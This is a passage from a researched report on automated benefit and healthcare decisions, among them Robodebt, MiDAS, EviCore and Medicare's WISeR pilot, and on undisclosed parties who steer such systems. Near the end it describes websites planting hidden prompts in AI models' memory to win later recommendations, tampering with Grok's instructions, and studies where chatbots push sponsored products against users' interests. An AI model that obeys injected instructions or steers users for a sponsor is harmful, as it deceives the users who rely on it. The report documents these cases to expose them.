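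The Robodebt scheme automated most of this work. A computer compared the records and sent people letters asking them to explain any difference. If someone did not reply, or could not find payslips from years earlier, the software spread their yearly income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt. At its peak the department sent about 20,000 letters a week. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

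Averaging goes wrong when income is uneven. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. Her income for the year is A$26,000, so the software treats her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

| | Actual earnings | Correct benefit | Averaged earnings | Benefit after averaging |
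|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 13 fortnights without work | A$0 | A$600 | A$1,000 | A$150 |
| Each of 13 fortnights with work | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$150 |

The student claims only when she has no work, and correctly receives A$600 each time. The software calculates that she should have received A$150 and bills her for the A$450 difference in each of those 13 fortnights. The bill totals A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

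Even if the software credited her with A$150 for every fortnight she worked, she would still appear to owe A$3,900. Her benefit reaches zero once she earns A$1,300 in a fortnight and cannot fall further, so the last A$700 of each pay packet should make no difference. But averaging moves that money into fortnights when she was entitled to a payment. Someone who earned the same amount every fortnight would not have had this problem.

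Few people on benefits earn a steady income throughout the year. Peter Whiteford, who studied income averaging for the official inquiry, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that the method suited students especially badly because the academic and tax years do not coincide. A student might work all summer and then claim support during term.

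The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, traced the rule to senior officials and ministers. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in late 2014 that debts based on averaging would not comply with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging or any need to change the law. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. Morrison rejected that finding. She also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading but stayed silent, aware that the promised savings depended on averaging.

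The government expected to save more than a billion dollars. The department also paid private debt collectors a commission on what they recovered. They were the closest thing to an outside interest, but they profited from a rule the government had chosen for its own reasons.

People who received a letter knew who was demanding money, but they could not see how the department had calculated the debt or that government lawyers had warned against the method. Some appealed and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that tribunal members rejected averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. The department did not appeal against these rulings, which kept the question from reaching the higher level of the tribunal, where decisions were public. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates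 complaints about the federal government, examined the scheme in 2017 but did not stop it, and Holmes found that the departments had misled that office. The same year, the department paid the consultancy PwC nearly A$1 million to review the scheme but never received a final report.

The government conceded in November 2019 that averaging alone could not support a debt, after Deanna Amato, a recipient, took it to court. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, in 2020 the government settled a class action, cancelled the averaged debts and apologised through Morrison, who was by then prime minister. Holmes later heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

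A sealed chapter of her final report recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution, according to the statement in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In 2024 a public service investigation found that twelve current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times, though it could not penalise those who had already left. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million. Identifiable people did have to explain themselves, but it took years, and taxpayers paid the compensation.

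### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had made a similar mistake two years before Robodebt began. In October 2013 it switched on MiDAS, a system built by Fast Enterprises, to process claims and look for fraud. Until then, an employee who suspected fraud had to investigate and decide whether the claimant had meant to deceive the agency, which required judgement because honest people also make mistakes on forms.

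MiDAS looked for differences between what workers and employers had reported. It sometimes created these differences by spreading three months of earnings evenly over the weeks, so that someone who lost a job halfway through the quarter seemed to have kept earning while on benefits. The system then sent a short questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped checking after finding work. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud. Michigan demanded the money back, added a fine of four times the amount, and could take the total from wages and tax refunds.

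The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the period up to August 2015. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and 85% were wrong. (The 93% figure that critics often quote comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 findings.) Employees had played some part in another 22,589 of the reviewed findings, and 44% of those were wrong, which is still a terrible error rate. The difference suggests that employees prevented some false accusations, although they may have handled clearer cases.

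Nobody was judging intent any more, so the discretion to do so had not really passed to a programmer. Whoever approved the design had decided that silence would count as proof of intent. Fines and interest went into a state fund that could help pay the agency's running costs, and the fund's balance rose from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016. This gave the agency a reason to tolerate false accusations, but there is no good evidence that anyone designed the system to produce them.

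Some people did not learn that the state of Michigan considered them frauds until it seized their tax refunds. They knew which agency was responsible, but its notices did not explain why it thought they had lied. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that they could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state settled for $20 million.

### Home care in Arkansas

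Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people on low incomes live at home. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of care they needed. The state then began running the nurse's answers through a formula from interRAI, an international network of researchers. The formula sorted people into 23 groups, and the state assigned each group a number of hours. A nurse who thought the result was too low could not add hours.

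Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed and eat, had her weekly hours of help cut from 56 to 32. The nurse could tell her only that the computer had produced the number. Her lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, found that small differences in the assessment answers could greatly change someone's hours. One assessor had recorded that a person with an amputated foot had no foot problems, because the foot was gone.

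The litigation revealed that a separate software company had coded the formula incorrectly. The program mishandled cerebral palsy, so hundreds of people were given the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Nobody seems to have wanted this. The researchers had written a different rule, the state thought it was using the researchers' rule, and the nurses could not see the calculation.

The courts focused on what the state had told people. In 2016 a federal judge found that the state's letters did not properly explain why it was cutting people's care. In a separate case in 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the state from using the formula on the people who had sued. It accepted evidence that, with fewer hours of care, some of them had gone without food or had to lie in their own waste. In 2018 a county judge struck down the rule for everyone because the public notice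 of the change had not mentioned the new formula. Within days the state tried to bring it back through an emergency rule, and the judge blocked that too.

These rulings protected people's right to know about a change and object to it. They did not establish how much care anyone should get, so Arkansas could adopt another formula as long as it gave proper notice. The state had defended the formula as fairer than the nurses, who could give different hours to people with similar needs. That was a reasonable concern, but the formula also repeated the same coding error across cases.

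### Australia's aged-care assessments

Australia has since removed human judgement from another large programme, this time with explicit legal backing. Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for services such as nursing and help with washing for older people. An assessor fills in a long questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* explains that software then applies section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 to give the person one of eight funding levels.

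Under the previous programme, a clinical assessor recommended a level to an official, who made the decision. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Guidance Framework for Home Care Package Level* (2024) was meant to make these recommendations more consistent without replacing clinical judgement. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* describes evidence at a Senate hearing that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Busselton-Dunsborough Times' *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that officials also told senators they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm.

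In a July 2026 submission to the Senate, *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program*, the government's own watchdog, the Inspector-General of Aged Care, objects that the program's assessment algorithm considers physical abilities before dementia. Someone with dementia who can physically take a shower may count as independent even if she would leave the hot tap running. The Inspector-General accepts that the tool was meant to make assessments consistent, but thinks that it and other features of the program also ration care and limit spending.

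A separate points system determines how long people wait. An older person gets one point for living alone, one for cognitive impairment and two for an urgent need for support at home. A woman with dementia who lives alone and urgently needs support at home scores four, one short of the "urgent" category. She would reach it if she were also at risk of homelessness. People in that category should get care within a month, while those in the lowest category can expect to wait seven or eight months. On 31 December 2025, 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue were classed as urgent.

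Here the government, not the assessor, controls the threshold. In June 2026 it changed the rules to give anyone with motor neurone disease five points automatically. The Inspector-General of Aged Care observes that tighter criteria give the government more time to release new places. Officials may not have chosen five points for that reason, but the government benefits financially when it can take longer to release them.

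Anyone can read the Rules, but it is hard to work out how a person's answers lead to a result. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises a report, published on 26 October 2026, in which the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" and found that the department had run the system unreasonably. The department had also failed to carry out two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry, one on explaining automated decisions and publishing their rules, the other on setting up a body to audit them. Earlier in October the department had published more about the algorithm, but the Ombudsman could not yet tell whether outside experts could use this information to reproduce the results.

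The department replied that it had run 22,000 live trials in 2023 and drawn on more than 200,000 later assessments. The Ombudsman answered that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool. Nobody has published an error rate like Michigan's, and the Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct.

Appeals give a rough indication of how often decisions are wrong. Aged Care Guide reports 989 requests for review under the new system, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June the department had finalised 606. It confirmed the original decision in 92 cases and changed or cancelled it in 132, while most of the rest ended because people withdrew or had no legal standing. The department therefore changed or cancelled the decision in 22% of finalised cases, but in 59% of those where it ruled on the original decision. Weisenberger (2026), in *algorithms make a decision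 where no human is accountable*, instead reports 834 challenges and a new result in 13% of completed reviews. Neither set of figures covers mistakes affecting people who never appealed.

As of early December 2026, assessors still cannot override the tool. In July the Senate passed a bill to return decisions to assessors, but it has not become law. The government prefers a narrower route for exceptional cases, which it expects to open in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. In late November a parliamentary committee again recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithm, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

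An override would help the woman with dementia if her assessor noticed the problem and used it, but as Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) points out, it would not fix the scoring that caused the mistake. The department can fairly reply that its budget is limited, so a higher level for one person may mean a longer wait for another. But someone still has to decide who waits, and at present that is determined under the Rules without anyone looking at the two people concerned.

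In Robodebt, officials used a calculation that the law did not allow, so a court case could end it. Here, the law itself prescribes the calculation and prevents assessors from replacing the result. An older person may be able to show that somebody recorded her answers wrongly, but if the answers are right and the rule is bad, she probably needs Parliament or the minister to change it.

### Who held control

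| System | Who used to judge each case | Who set the new rule | Who stood to gain | What outsiders could not easily see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Department staff | Senior officials and ministers | The federal budget; debt collectors | The averaging method and the legal advice against it |
| MiDAS | Fraud investigators | The state agency and its contractors | A state penalty fund | The grounds for each accusation |
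| Arkansas home care | Visiting nurses | The state, with an outside formula and a contractor's code | The state budget | The new formula and an error in the code |
| Support at Home | Clinical assessors and officials | The federal government | The federal budget | How answers produced a funding level |

A known public agency adopted the rule in all four cases, and investigators did not find a secret party in control of any of these systems. Outside suppliers did important technical work in at least Michigan and Arkansas. Part of each agency's conduct was still hard to see.

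In Arkansas and Colorado, nobody appears to have knowingly chosen an important part of the result. The Arkansas coding error is the clearest example, and most of Colorado's wrong benefit rules were similar. In Michigan, somebody chose to treat silence as fraud, but probably didn't expect the agency to accuse tens of thousands of innocent people. Robodebt is harder to excuse as an accident, because officials had the legal warning before the scheme began. With Support at Home, the government deliberately removed the override, but nobody has shown whether it understood what the scoring would do to people with dementia.

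The power to set a general rule moved to designers and buyers, as those who locate control with them would expect, but the power to make an exception sometimes disappeared instead of moving. When an Arkansas nurse lost the ability to give Dobbs more hours, the researchers and programmers did not gain it. They had never met Dobbs, and their formula could not account for anything outside its inputs.

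Like Colorado's, these four cases are a biased sample because they include only failures that came to light. We can't use them to estimate how often automation goes wrong, and a sponsor who was never caught would not appear among them.

That omission matters less for Robodebt than for the others. Holmes could compel people to give evidence, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents. If a hidden sponsor had been behind the averaging rule, she would have had a good chance of finding evidence of it. The courts in Michigan and Arkansas asked whether the state had treated people lawfully, and had little reason to follow payments between companies. Private contractors that approve or refuse medical care for insurers usually face even less scrutiny, and some have more to gain from a refusal.

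## Can an undisclosed party steer automated decisions?

Contractors that review treatments for American health insurers have a stake in medical software. So do drug makers, which want the software that doctors use to favour their products. Prosecutors, journalists and campaigners have obtained enough documents about both businesses to show how a party that patients never see can influence a decision. They have had less success finding out how many decisions changed as a result.

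Someone who wants to steer a system can apply pressure in at least six places, and each has a documented case.

| Where influence enters | Documented case | What the people affected could not see |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Practice Fusion built an alert for doctors to raise opioid sales | An opioid maker had paid for the alert |
| Reference guidelines | Drug companies allegedly chose the guidelines behind other Practice Fusion alerts | The drug companies' part in the alerts |
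| Decision threshold | EviCore could change the score below which its staff reviewed a request | The threshold and the reasons for moving it |
| Data | Carelon allegedly set its fax machines to cut off long medical files | The page limit |
| Standing instructions | Someone rewrote the instructions of the chatbot Grok | The change and who made it |
| Payment terms | Medicare pays contractors in its WISeR pilot a share of the spending they prevent | The results, until a lawsuit (the payment formula is public) |

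Carelon, which reviews treatment requests for insurers, paid $13 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit. According to ProPublica, the lawsuit alleged that the company's fax machines accepted only five to ten pages, and that its staff then refused longer requests because documents were missing. Carelon denied this and admitted no fault. If the allegation is true, the employee who refused a request may have applied the rules correctly to the pages she had, so checking how she or the software reached the decision would not have revealed the problem.

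### An opioid maker buys an alert

Nobody has shown that anyone tampered with Albania's Diella, but Practice Fusion has admitted selling influence over its software. The San Francisco company made software that doctors used to keep patient records. While a doctor worked on a record, the software could display an alert suggesting what to do next, but the doctor still made every decision.

The US Department of Justice's January 2020 announcement, *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, describes what Practice Fusion admitted. The company asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, which release the drug over many hours. The opioid maker's marketing department provided the money and helped design the alert. Practice Fusion had promised that the extra prescriptions would more than repay the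 cost. The announcement does not name the opioid maker, but in November 2020 Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin, pleaded guilty to federal charges that included paying kickbacks to Practice Fusion.

The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had made thirteen similar deals with drug companies. In return for "sponsorship" payments, it allegedly let the companies choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when a doctor would see it and, in some cases, draft its wording. The government said the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Practice Fusion settled these claims without a court deciding whether they were true.

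The $145 million is a poor measure of the harm the alerts did, because part of it settled claims unrelated to drug companies. About $26 million was a criminal fine and the forfeited payment. The other $118.6 million settled civil claims, including the unrelated accusation that Practice Fusion cheated to get its software certified, which allowed doctors who used it to claim federal subsidies they were not entitled to.

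It is also unclear how much the alerts changed prescribing. The Department of Justice said that doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but did not estimate how many they would have written anyway. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar patients whose doctors did and did not see the alert, ideally with the software choosing at random which doctors saw it. Practice Fusion's sales pitch promised a good return, which shows what both companies expected but is weak evidence that the alerts worked.

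Practice Fusion is still the clearest known example of an undisclosed party. Doctors knew whose software they were using, but the company presented its alerts as unbiased medical information, and patients had even less reason to suspect that a marketing department had helped write them. The deal was also simpler than the bribe in the clinic chain model because Practice Fusion itself was the seller, so requiring more of its employees to approve each alert might not have helped.

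The settlement took account of this by requiring Practice Fusion to hire an independent organisation that would review every sponsored alert and could block it. The company also had to publish documents about its misconduct, but it did not have to give up sponsored alerts altogether.

### EviCore's dial

EviCore, which the insurer Cigna owns, reviews treatment requests for more than 100 insurers. About 100 million Americans have insurance that uses EviCore. In 2024 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum, a news service, investigated the company using internal documents and dozens of interviews, mostly with people who wanted to remain anonymous.

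When a doctor requests approval for a scan, for instance, EviCore's software estimates how likely the request is to succeed. If the score is high enough, the software approves the scan immediately. Otherwise it passes the request to nurses and doctors, who compare it with the company's guidelines. The software cannot refuse a request, and only a doctor can issue a final refusal.

Five former employees told ProPublica that EviCore could raise or lower the number of refusals by changing the score below which requests were reviewed, a threshold some insiders called "the dial". For example, they said, it could review every request that scored below 95% instead of only those below 75%.

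Suppose EviCore receives 1,000 requests and its scores are accurate, meaning reviewers would approve 85 of every 100 requests that score 85%. The request counts and average scores below are invented.

| Score | Requests | Average score | Refusals if staff review them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 75% | 200 | 60% | 80 |
| From 75% to just under 95% | 300 | 85% | 45 |
| 95% or higher | 500 | 98% | 10 |

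Raising the threshold from 75% to 95% increases the number of requests that staff review from 200 to 500, and the number they refuse from 80 to 125. The reviewers are no stricter and the guidelines haven't changed, but staff refuse 45 more patients a treatment that the software would otherwise have approved within seconds.

Those 45 refusals could all be correct. Insurers point to studies in which 20% to 45% of some treatments were wasteful or ineffective, and a lower threshold lets more of these through. We therefore can't tell from the refusal rate whether EviCore set the threshold badly. Its reasons for moving the threshold are better evidence. Several former employees said that EviCore sometimes moved it because the company had not saved an insurer enough money to justify its contract, and that it could do this without telling the insurer.

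Some contracts gave EviCore a more direct interest in refusals. If an insurer had been spending $10 million a year on MRI scans, EviCore might agree to pay for the scans itself and keep whatever remained of the $10 million, or share it with the insurer. Other contracts paid a flat fee. EviCore's salespeople also promised insurers that every dollar spent on its services would save them $3.

Cigna replied on EviCore's behalf that the company uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care". It said the staff who develop the algorithms work separately from those who review requests, and that decisions follow the same guidelines for every client. All of that could be true without contradicting the former employees, because software that can only approve requests still determines how many reach a person who can refuse them.

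EviCore is a known company, but its role is partly hidden. In late 2021 Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old welder in Ohio, received a letter from his insurer, UnitedHealthcare, refusing a heart examination that his doctor had requested. One sentence in tiny type disclosed that EviCore had made the decision. EviCore refused the examination a second time, and Cupp died of cardiac arrest the following March. Of four heart specialists ProPublica consulted, three thought the examination was appropriate, and the fourth would have started with the cheaper test that EviCore later approved. There is no evidence about what score Cupp's request received, or whether a different threshold would have helped him.

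If the former employees are right, some insurers also did not know that EviCore had raised its threshold to make its savings look better. An insurer might know EviCore well and benefit from the savings without knowing this, which is a principal-agent problem between a deployer and its supplier. But insurers were sometimes involved. Aetna and Cigna had asked for plans that sent more requests to reviewers, according to one former employee, and other insurers asked EviCore to be less strict when doctors or employers complained.

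Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the number of manual reviews did not appear to break any rules. He was more troubled by contracts that reward a company for reducing payments, because the law requires an objective evaluation of each request.

Reviewers' guidelines can also lead to wrongful refusals. A 2018 federal audit found that EviCore's outdated cancer guidelines had contributed to inappropriate refusals for 30 patients. EviCore retrained its staff. Nobody has shown that it left the guidelines out of date on purpose, but delaying an update can save money when a newer treatment costs more.

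Refusal figures can also understate a reviewer's influence, because some doctors stop asking for approval. In Vermont, where EviCore reviewed scans for the state's Medicaid programme, requests for heart scans fell by 38% in just over a year. EviCore calls this the "sentinel effect" and says that doctors learn to avoid inappropriate requests. Doctors told ProPublica that they also give up on legitimate ones. We can't tell from the number of requests which explanation is right. Patients whose doctors never asked also have no refusal to appeal.

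### How a refusal earns money in Medicare's pilot

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, doctors rarely needed prior authorisation, or approval before treating a patient. That changed on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, when the government began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) describes the pilot as one of the largest expansions of prior authorisation in traditional Medicare's history.

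A private technology company reviews requests in each state with the help of AI. The pilot covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections for back pain. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City for his injections. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval, and he had to make the trip again about a month later.

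A doctor can ask a WISeR contractor for approval before treatment or provide the treatment and let the contractor review the bill. In both cases, the companies that normally process Medicare's payments must follow the contractor's decision. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the contractors. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that Medicare reimburses its ordinary payment companies for the cost of reviewing claims, whether or not they deny them. WISeR's contractors earn money from requests that do not lead to a paid claim.

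The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has published the formula. According to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the payment for refusing a request in advance is:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is roughly what Medicare spends on average when a patient in that area receives the treatment. The discount removes savings that Medicare would have made anyway. It equals the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier lowers the payment if the contractor performs poorly on measures such as accuracy and speed.

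Suppose the benchmark is $4,000 and the discount is 10%. A contractor with a good quality score earns $4,000 × 0.9 × 0.25 = $900 for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval.

CMS has built in several safeguards. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says a qualified clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The contractor must pay for these extra reviews but can earn only one payment per patient for each treatment, which gives it a reason to decide correctly the first time. If a resubmission or appeal succeeds, the contractor normally loses its payment. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold money or remove a contractor from the pilot.

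The quality multiplier is a weak safeguard because it cannot fall below 90%. In the example, even the worst possible score would reduce the payment only from $900 to $810. Losing the whole payment is a much stronger deterrent, but it requires somebody to challenge the refusal. If a contractor is paid $900 for each refusal, wrongly refuses 100 requests, and doctors get 60 of the refusals reversed, it still earns $36,000 from the other 40. If doctors get 95 reversed, it earns $4,500, which might not cover the cost of reviewing all 100 requests.

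A successful resubmission cancels the contractor's payment for the original refusal only if the doctor sends it within 120 days. After that, CMS treats it as a new request. The guide's wording suggests that the contractor could then keep its payment for refusing a treatment it later approved.

CMS also caps the approval rate that a contractor can require before exempting doctors and suppliers from WISeR's reviews. From July 2026, they could become exempt if they had made at least ten requests and the contractor had approved at least 90% of them. A contractor can make this exemption easier to get but cannot require a rate above 90%. Without that limit, a contractor could have kept reviewing reliable doctors in the hope of finding something to refuse.

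The government defends WISeR by saying that it leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and only checks earlier that a treatment meets them. CMS cites an estimate that about a quarter of American health spending is waste, and private Medicare plans already use similar technology. Paying reviewers out of savings also has some precedent, since Medicare already gives some auditors a share of the overpayments they recover. But those auditors work after Medicare has paid the bill, whereas a WISeR contractor can refuse approval before the patient is treated.

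The health department told the GAO that participation was voluntary. The GAO replied that it was voluntary for the contractors, but that doctors in the six states had little choice. It also accepted that the effect on actual decisions was still unclear.

### What the WISeR records show

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for documents about the pilot and published about 1,000 pages on 8 September. Cohen (2026) says in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that these pages show widespread delays and refusals, "operational chaos" and reports of harm to patients. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) say in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* that EFF released more than 800 further pages on 27 October.

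*His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports that the lawsuit brought to light 5,944 refusals and a wait of 83 days. One contractor initially refused 53% of requests, and decisions that should have taken 72 hours sometimes took weeks or months, according to Monitor's *Polom Trumpove umetne inteligence v zdravstvu*. That refusal rate is startling, but it doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. Some requests may have lacked documents, and CMS had chosen these services because it suspected that doctors overused them. To find out, an independent doctor would need to recheck a random sample of the refusals.

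The October release includes warnings that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Some were 23 days old, although the company had agreed to decide within three days.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had not sent any decision letters on requests for prior approval.
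- Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold its payments.
- Virtix Health, in Washington, sent out blank or incomplete decision letters. CMS also questioned whether its pattern of refusals followed the programme's guidance.

Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the technical problems had not affected its medical reviews. The release contains no written replies from the other two.

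Most of these failures look more like poor preparation than attempts to earn more money. A contractor earns nothing by leaving a request unanswered, and a missing portal makes its own work harder. The letter to Virtix comes closest to the concern about hidden interests, but CMS did not say that the payment formula caused the pattern. Researchers could test this by comparing how often contractors refuse expensive and cheap treatments when the medical evidence is equally strong. If money influences their decisions, contractors should refuse the expensive treatments more often, because those refusals earn them more.

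Delays can hurt patients whatever the cause. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks for approval alone. But Hanson notes that CMS's letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

CMS has named the WISeR contractors and published how they earn their money, so their role is far less hidden than EviCore's. The American Medical Association was able to criticise the incentive in July 2025, before the pilot began, but outsiders could not see how the contractors were performing until EFF went to court.

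Congress has come close to stopping the pilot. The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funding it in June 2026, but that bill stalled. On 16 July the Senate defeated an attempt by Democrats to end WISeR in a party-line vote (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). In April, CMS had delayed two of the planned services, including deep brain stimulation, to allow more time to prepare (Georgetown CHIR, *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*). In early December the pilot was still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

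### Grok's changed instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up the false claim of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time to require a particular answer on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process and broken its policies, but it did not publicly name the person responsible.

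It was the second such incident that year. In February users had discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's co-founders blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, prevent employees from changing them without a review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

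The public knew the company but not the person who acted in May. There is no evidence that anybody paid for either change, and Grok was answering questions, not deciding claims for benefits or treatment. Still, the incidents show that a small change can redirect a system that runs on written instructions. EviCore's threshold can only make reviews more or less common, whereas a sentence added to a chatbot's instructions can favour a person, a company or a political opinion.

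People noticed the May change within hours because Grok kept bringing up South Africa in unrelated conversations. An instruction to recommend a certain chain of clinics only to people who ask about rehabilitation would not produce such odd answers. Publishing the instructions would expose that instruction only if the published version matched the one in use, and would not reveal anything that companies further along the supply chain had added.

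### Paid recommendations

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. It labels them, keeps them separate from the chatbot's answers and says they do not influence those answers. That is more open than Practice Fusion's alerts, which looked like ordinary medical advice. A bigger risk is that a company could instruct the assistant itself to favour a sponsor.

Francesco Salvi, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro tested how well a chatbot can steer people towards sponsored products in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026). About 2,000 people chose a book from a large catalogue, using an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". When the search engine gave these books better positions, people chose one 22% of the time, hardly more than chance. When the chatbot tried to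 persuade them, they chose one 61% of the time. Most people did not notice the chatbot was steering them, and labelling the books as sponsored did not significantly reduce the effect.

We lack this kind of measurement for Practice Fusion. Because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, the books' appeal can't explain the difference. But people may be easier to sway about a book than about surgery, and a doctor choosing a drug has training that these participants lacked. The experiment also shows what a chatbot can do when somebody tells it to promote a product, but it isn't evidence that any company has secretly given a chatbot that instruction.

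Commercial models seem to follow such instructions. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), by Addison Wu and colleagues, tested a range of models in situations where the company running the chatbot would gain from advice that was worse for the user. Most of the models favoured the company in at least some of these situations. In 83% of trials, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative.

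A business can also try to influence an assistant without paying the company that runs it. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers described websites with a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already typed in. Along with a request for a summary, the prompt included an instruction to remember the website's owner as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Some assistants save such instructions and use them in later conversations. Over 60 days, the researchers found more than 50 of these hidden prompts, from 31 companies.

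Microsoft counted attempts, so we can infer little about how often they worked, and it has added protections to its own assistant. But suppose the stroke patient's daughter once clicked such a button on a clinic chain's website. Months later she asks her assistant where her father should go for rehabilitation, and it suggests that chain. She has no reason to connect the two events. Neither the assistant's maker nor the insurer has taken any money, so an auditor examining their contracts and payments would find nothing wrong. She could find the evidence in the assistant's saved notes about her, but only if she thought to look there.

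## Do human reviewers notice or stop hidden influence?

The stroke patient's daughter may hope that someone at the insurer would notice if a clinic chain had influenced the insurer's software as well as her assistant, but the cases so far are discouraging. The doctors who saw Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts made every prescribing decision themselves, and EviCore's reviewers applied the same guidelines no matter how many cases the threshold sent them. Yet many laws rely on a person to catch problems with automated decisions.

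### Green's two objections

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should supervise government software. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials remain free to disagree with the software, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

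Green first objects that these policies assume abilities that people have mostly failed to show. Police in London who used live facial recognition thought the computer's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often disagree with risk scores, but frequently to jail people the software would release, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations don't reliably help, because they can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Green cites an exception in Allegheny County, where staff screening child neglect reports overrode many of the software's errors.

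Green also objects that a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a bad system. If an agency doesn't trust its software to decide cases, he thinks it should improve the software or stop using it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court instead let judges see COMPAS scores on condition that they used their own discretion. It then upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the scores if they never change a sentence, and that if they do change sentences, the court needed to ask whether they were good enough.

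Most of this evidence concerns errors and bias, not secret sponsors. But a sponsor's influence would probably be harder to spot than a false match between two faces, since the sponsor would want each decision to look reasonable.

### Who takes the blame

Detroit police made the first known wrongful arrest in the United States to result from a faulty facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system immediately blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. According to Green, the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

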